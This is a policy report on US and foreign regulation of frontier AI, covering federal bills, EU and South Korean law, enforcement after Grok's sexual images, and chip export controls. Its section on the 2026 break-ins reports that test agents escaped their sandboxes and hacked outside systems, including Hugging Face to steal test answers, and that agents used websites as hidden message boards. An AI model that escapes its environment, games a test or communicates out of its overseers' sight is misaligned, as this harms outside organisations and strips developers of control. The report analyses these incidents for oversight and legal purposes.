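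The biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028, eight months after the first Illinois audits are due to begin. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also take time to put into practice, because the Commerce Department would have to set up the new regulator and there would have to be enough qualified testers.

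### Anthropic's draft and the new Congress

Anthropic had been circulating its own, weaker bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The state laws use the same figures to define catastrophic risk. But California requires a company to plan for a risk of that size when it is foreseeable and material, whereas the draft would have let the government intervene only when disaster was imminent.

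Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving a judge, because it lost two products in June to a letter that gave no details. The imminence requirement is harder to defend, because officials may know that a model can help people make a biological weapon without knowing of anyone about to use it that way. By the time an attack is imminent, the model may be widely available. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic conceded this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

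Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of all three proposals will have to start again. The new majority makes a strong House or Senate bill more likely, but it can't enact one on its own. Most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. He remained opposed to regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), although two weeks later he signed an accord that contemplated turning its voluntary steps into law. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is therefore important, but the bill would need many more Republicans.

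### The European Union and South Korea

The European Union already has a binding law that covers the main American developers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk.

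A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, a company has two days to file a first incident report after serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious security breach, ten after a death and 15 after other serious harm. A breach includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's control, even if nobody is hurt. The code would therefore cover the escape in the example above, had it succeeded, more clearly than California's law does.

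The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

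However, the EU has not carried out its law on schedule. Developers of general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the new date is August 2028. The duties for frontier models remain in place, but the delays show that passing a statute does not guarantee prompt protection.

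South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce safety risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. On paper, California's penalties are far harsher. But South Korea has a national law that the ministry can strengthen through regulations, and it passed one despite having far fewer frontier developers to supervise.

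The United States is not unusual in lacking a strong national statute. Britain has no frontier AI law and relies on companies to give its AI Security Institute access voluntarily, while China requires registration mainly for services open to its own public. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an international consensus on published safety frameworks. The American states have helped build that consensus, but the federal government opposed their efforts.

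### A national standard or a patchwork

Supporters of the state laws argue that three states are enough to set a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up that much business or to write a separate safety framework for the rest of the country. OpenAI, which supported the Illinois bill along with Anthropic, has called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states with matching laws lead and Congress follows.

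Critics see state AI laws as a growing burden. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an "emerging patchwork", and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, argues for uniform national standards instead. Companies do face many different state rules on matters such as chatbots and hiring, but the complaint is much weaker for frontier safety, because the three laws share a threshold and most of their definitions. A developer can publish one framework, hire one auditor and send every incident report within 72 hours. California's law also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

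A stronger objection is that the state laws standardise disclosure and do little else. They do not let officials test a model before release or block one that looks dangerous. States also lack the federal government's access to classified intelligence, which officials may need to judge whether a model would help a foreign attacker. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Those choices can make the reports more useful, but they cannot add powers that the legislature left out. Congress could also override all of the state laws with a single statute.

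These are reasons to add a federal law, but not to remove the state laws first. If a weak federal statute displaced them, Americans could have less protection than they have now. A strong statute could also leave them less protected for a year or two if it took a long time to start working. The better design is a federal minimum that states may exceed, at least until federal testing works. All three proposals of December 2026 take this approach. Until one passes, the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier safety come from state governments that acted against the wishes of the White House.

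## Enforcement after Grok's sexual images and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced huge numbers of sexual images of real people, including children. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computer systems. By early December no federal agency had announced a penalty in either case, although state officials had opened several investigations.

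### The laws that already apply

AI companies must obey the same general laws as other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The ban on unfairness could therefore cover a dangerous AI product whose maker never lied about it. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under this general power. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

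The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* cites the act as evidence that the two parties can agree on AI safety. The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek about $53,000 per violation. But the duty took effect only in May 2026, months after the Grok scandal, and it applies only after a victim finds and reports an image.

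State attorneys general enforce state consumer protection laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. Private citizens can sue for negligence or over a defective product, but they must show that the product injured them. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it also protects companies from liability for what their chatbots write or draw.

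### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. DW reports three million in under two weeks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 were images of child sexual abuse.

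X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers. It then announced stronger limits in mid-January under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. California opened an investigation at about the same time, so X also faced pressure within the United States.

| Authority | First formal action in 2026 | Sanction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
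| US federal agencies | None announced | None announced | No known case against xAI over the images |
| California attorney general | Investigation, 14 January | Demand to stop, 16 January; no fine announced | No outcome announced |
| Indonesia | Block on Grok, 10 January | Three-week block | Access restored with conditions |
| Malaysia | Block on Grok, 11 January | Block of nearly two weeks | Access restored |
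| Ofcom (Britain) | Investigation, 12 January | None | Open |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | None | Open |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, cutting off access to Grok within two weeks of the first images and restoring it after X promised safeguards. Blocks like these stop the harm while officials investigate, but they also cut off lawful users, and a government can easily use the same power against political speech.

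In January, 35 state attorneys general also wrote to xAI, demanding that it protect people from such images. Victims have sued the company too, and Vergnolle mentions a complaint that it failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". A court could award more than a regulator would, but the victims have to pay for lawyers and wait for a ruling.

The European record is less impressive than the number of investigations suggests. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the serious risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that X had filed three yearly risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and that in one it classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The duty to assess risks did not prevent the scandal, and the Commission has still not decided its case more than ten months after opening it. The Commission could fine X up to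 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Politis' *'X' Rated*.

Britain has been just as slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator stopped examining X's duties to children in October, after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Digital Policy Alert, it concluded in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI itself because British law covers only some kinds of chatbot. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that Britain's privacy regulator has opened its own investigation.

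The EU and Britain have at least used laws that could lead to large fines, while the US government has opposed one of Europe's penalties against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for transparency failures unrelated to Grok, including misleading users with its paid blue check marks. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department asked in September to support X's attempt to have an EU court annul the fine. It was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months. A government may reasonably defend its companies against foreign rules it considers unfair, but this intervention could make European regulators more cautious about the Grok case, as Vergnolle fears. That could also hurt American users, who benefit when X makes its product safer for Europeans.

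The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, and the ban took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing law.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did this to steal the answers to the test, according to the letter that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent on behalf of 15 states. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and counted about 17,000 actions by the attacker. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to the letter, OpenAI did not know its agent had escaped until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to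 the FBI.

A security executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI then disclosed that the agent had entered accounts at four other services, as eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports.

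In September, outsiders uncovered earlier incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about a group of agents that had taken over the site and used it as a message board. Researchers found that agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) says this did not amount to hacking.

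Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in their legal analysis, *AI Gone Rogue*, that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

No public report describes a physical injury. The victims were businesses and account holders whose systems the agents entered without permission. It is more worrying that neither company knew at the time what its models were doing, and that OpenAI learned of the most serious break-in only because the victim had noticed it.

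### Who investigated the break-ins

State officials were the most active. On 3 August the 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Without a court order, they asked it to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that had led to the intrusion until it could show it could run them safely.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence, on 24 August. California revealed its own on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware then opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Baker's (2026) *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Delaware and California may have more influence than other states because their attorneys general allowed OpenAI to restructure as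 a for-profit company in 2025 on conditions that included safety oversight.

Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in September and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the outside review of the incident, by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, was incomplete and limited in scope. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, Hawley accused OpenAI of withholding details from the reviewers, while the company said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Congressional inquiries can expose facts and embarrass executives, but Congress cannot fine a company for its past conduct.

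Reports that no federal sanction followed the break-ins appear to be correct. By early December, no federal agency had announced a criminal charge, a fine or a binding order against OpenAI or Anthropic over them. Federal officials may still have acted, since the FBI knew about the Hugging Face intrusion and criminal investigations are usually secret. But OpenAI kept the government's business. On 10 September the company announced, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), an agreement giving public agencies free licences and half-price usage.

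The break-ins also did not prevent the release of stronger models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September while acknowledging that it was "less monitorable", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat. However, Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

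### Whether the break-ins were a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law on hacking. Trump's June 2026 order told the attorney general to prioritise its use against people who break into computers with AI. Cohen and colleagues argue that developers could be liable under a provision that punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could count as reckless. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

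However, a prosecutor can rely on recklessness only for the damage and must still show that someone intended the access. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI's engineers wanted their models to enter Hugging Face. In both cases that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendant sent out the software deliberately. Robert Morris released a self-copying program into other people's computers, and it spread across university and military machines and did more damage than he had expected. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991. Porsche sent a software update that caused unintended damage, and a court let a customer's lawsuit over it continue.

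A civil negligence claim may fit better, because the victim would only have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss. Hugging Face could bring such a claim, but its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation after the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). AI companies are also often one another's customers and suppliers, which gives them a reason to settle quietly. Private lawsuits may therefore do little to establish what care a developer owes to outsiders.

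In the Fable shutdown a month earlier, the Commerce Department acted over a weakness that had not led to any known attack, yet it announced no measure after models broke into outside systems. Some difference is understandable, because Fable was available to the public, whereas OpenAI's break-in happened during internal tests, which an export ban would not obviously have stopped. Anthropic also received no known penalty for its own break-ins, which weakens any suspicion that officials were simply favouring its rival OpenAI. But the contrast shows that the federal government's use of its power over AI companies does not depend predictably on how much harm they cause.

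### The FTC's wider record

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about false advertising. It announced at least 11 AI cases between September 2024 and August 2025, beginning with five on one day under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000. AccessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people. Other companies had exaggerated the accuracy of their AI products or promised customers easy income from AI-run online shops. The Trump administration continued this work, bringing three of the 11 cases.

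These cases protected buyers from fraud, but none concerned dangerous abilities in a frontier model. The FTC can do more than police advertising. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. The FTC could bring a similar case against a chatbot developer without a new law.

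In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, a writing service. The agency had accused Rytr of giving customers a tool for generating fake product reviews and had banned the company from selling it. Under the AI Action Plan, the agency had to review orders that burden innovation, and it then decided that the original complaint had not shown a violation. There is a good argument for this decision, because the agency had not shown that Rytr's customers actually published false reviews. Still, it is a warning that a change of government can weaken enforcement without a change in the law.

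The FTC has also been slow to deal with leading developers. It opened an inquiry into OpenAI in July 2023, partly over a bug that had exposed users' payment details and chats, according to Engadget's *FTC opens investigation into ChatGPT creator OpenAI*. It has not announced a penalty from it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders are part of a study, which can inform later cases but cannot impose penalties.

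### Lawsuits over chatbots and minors

States and families have acted more forcefully over harm to children. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after he killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a judge allowed the case to proceed. In November the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families for undisclosed sums. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month.

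OpenAI also made changes after a lawsuit blamed ChatGPT for another teenager's suicide. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But in December, 42 attorneys general warned five leading developers that they could be liable for dangerous chatbot answers, according to Parameter.

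On 12 June 2026, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena covered minors, older users, health data and models' tendency to flatter users, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a strong reason to take the investigation seriously.

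Washington has also left the states more freedom to protect children. The German Marshall Fund notes that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. California already has a law on companion chatbots, under which people it was meant to protect can sue.

### Fines and suspensions abroad

Foreign regulators have used their powers over AI products more often than federal agencies have, but not always successfully. The table compares some of the main sanctions since 2024.

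| Authority | Target and reason | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | DoNotPay, false advertising | $193,000 |
| FTC | AccessiBe, false advertising | $1 million |
| Texas | Meta, facial recognition without consent | $1.4 billion settlement |
| Italy | OpenAI, privacy and age checks | €15 million, which a court later annulled |
| Italy | Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika, privacy and age checks | €5 million |
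| Italy | DeepSeek, privacy | Block on the service |
| Netherlands | Clearview AI, database of faces | €30.5 million |
| China | AI apps and services that broke content and registration rules | More than 3,500 products removed or otherwise dealt with in 2025 |

Italy's privacy regulator has been the boldest in Europe. It suspended ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 and got OpenAI to give users more information and control over their data. It could act long before the EU's AI Act took effect because it used existing privacy law. But a Rome court annulled the larger of its two fines in March 2026. Clearview, an American company with no office in Europe, called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers under the AI Act too briefly for its lack of a record to mean much.

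China's figure comes from the first stage of a campaign by its internet regulator, which also removed about 960,000 items of content. The campaign covered face-swapping tools and apps that digitally undress people, but also services that had not completed the required state registration. The figure is evidence that Chinese officials enforce their rules on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how much of this enforcement made people safer.

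The largest sanction in the table, by amount, came from a US state. Private lawsuits can be just as costly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove their individual losses, as most victims of unsafe AI would have to.

### Whether general law is enough

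Defenders of the American approach argue that courts and general laws already deter harm. A company must take care with any product, however new, so legislators do not have to predict each danger. The chatbot cases support this argument, because companies changed their products after families sued. The approach also lets a state act when the federal government will not, and 50 state attorneys general are harder for companies to capture than one regulator.

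Critics object that the law acts too late. The Florida family waited almost two years after the boy's death for a settlement. Europe's slow progress on Grok shows that regulators with special powers can be late too. But a regulator can demand precautions before anyone gets hurt, while a private plaintiff usually needs an injury before suing.

Liability is weakest against catastrophes. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the covid pandemic would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion by 2024. No AI developer could pay compensation on that scale if its model helped someone cause a similar pandemic, so the most it could lose in a lawsuit is a fraction of the possible harm. Insurance could help if the law required it, but insurers could not cover the largest losses either.

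General law also handles near misses poorly, because courts award damages only for the harm that happened, however much worse it could have been. A model that escapes a test and enters a software company's servers may cause a modest loss, even if the same failure could have disabled a hospital. The developer then has little legal reason to fear the smaller incident, although it is the best warning of the larger one. Reporting duties can bring such warnings to officials, but the 15 attorneys general could only ask OpenAI to stop. Someone must also have the authority to make a developer fix its tests before it runs them again.

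## Export controls on AI chips for China

The federal government has regulated AI hardware much more strictly than AI models. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and wilfully selling without one is a crime. Because these controls restrict developers in a rival country rather than in the United States, people disagree about whether they count as safety policy.

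### How chips limit AI training

Developers train a frontier model by running tens of thousands of chips together for weeks or months. A developer with a tenth as many chips must train for ten times as long or do a tenth of the computation. Developers also need chips to test new ideas and to run finished models for customers.

China cannot easily replace American chips with its own. American rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it has never delivered one to China. Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer therefore uses older machines, which produce fewer working chips at a higher cost. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

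### How the rules measure a chip

BIS mainly uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's top speed by the number of bits, or binary digits, in each number the chip works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP because the bit length is half as large.

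A chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H200's 15,832. Some slower chips also need one because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Without this second measure, a buyer could get around the first by combining many small chips. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

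The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some license applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will almost certainly refuse them, and others case by case. Since January 2026, it has reviewed applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips' TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, matters most for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly.

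| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Review of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The 21,000 limit is just above the TPP of the MI325X. BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set the limit to fit them.

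### From the first rules to the AI Diffusion Rule

Publishing the limits on chip exports makes clear what is legal, but it also lets companies design chips that fall just below them. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia quickly designed the A800 and H800 for China, which exchanged data more slowly but kept most of their processing power. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the limit on data exchange and added one based on performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance was just below the limit for a chip of its density. The H20 was slow at training models but good at running them, since it read its memory faster than the H100, a more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell to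 China.

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained cut off. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise through an agreement with Washington.

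The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Outside the 18 allied countries, only companies based in an allied country could store those weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. This part of the rule had the clearest safety purpose, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had argued that the caps would drive countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes, a reasonable concern because the caps applied to many friendly countries. BIS promised a simpler replacement, but AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that he did not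 want to replace the rule. In November BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, though the Commerce Department had used a private letter in June to control two Claude models.

### The H20 ban and the H200 sales

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said China would not get America's best chips, "not even our third best". In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

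On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance. On the same day the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which prosecutors described as a threat to national security.

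The administration collects the government's share through a 25% tariff rather than an export tax or a licence fee. The tariff applies when the chips enter the United States, where they have to be tested before an exporter can send them on to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export control law bars BIS from charging for licence applications.

The January 2026 rule set the conditions for these sales. The exporter must certify that the order will not delay chips for American customers or use factory capacity needed to supply them. It may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia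 and Iran.

The testing and screening could make diversion harder. But most of the other conditions protect the supply of chips to American customers. None of them requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to protect the weights of models trained on the chips.

### Who received licences in 2026

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a rarely invoked power to publish records of the applications. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved over 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 order, in a little over three days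 at 40% of full speed.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Being listed also does not prove that a company would use these chips for military work.

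Reports about smaller companies are more worrying. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that BIS had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or build them into servers, and that some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that two of the companies had empty offices. Mast called two firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts, but he was not certain BIS had approved sales to them. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

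The records described the chips as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. Kessler told Congress in mid-July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". Shipments then grew, and on 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from selling H200s and related chips in China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia also said it had stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

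Nvidia says the reviews took more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions. BIS says several agencies take part in its decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that approving about one chip in four did not look careless. That ratio is weak evidence of care, because applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If BIS did approve companies with empty offices, its checks failed at a basic level.

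### Megaspeed and rented chips

A Chinese company can get around the controls by smuggling chips into China or by renting them in another country. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, has drawn attention to both methods. It faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

On 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published an unusual joint statement on the case. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

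This timeline shows that officials were investigating Megaspeed well before the press scandal of autumn 2026. But about two years after the investigation began, they had announced no charges, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the company was still not on the blacklist on 10 November. Prosecutors may have wanted to avoid disturbing their case. House Democrats have requested records to find out whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

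Renting was a larger gap, because a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that it could not import. On 16 November the administration released an interim rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. Because it controls the sale of the chips, BIS does not have to claim that using a computer remotely is itself an export. That claim was the weak point of its case against Anthropic.

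The rule treats computing power as significant when the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese developer could not train a frontier model at one site while staying below the limit. The rule counts chips together across data centres that are linked to share work, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by dividing a large training run between sites.

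The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a White House body. This suggests that the White House did not trust BIS to write it. The House of Representatives had voted to control remote access ten months earlier, so the problem was well known before the scandal.

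### Smuggling cases and the people who enforce the rules

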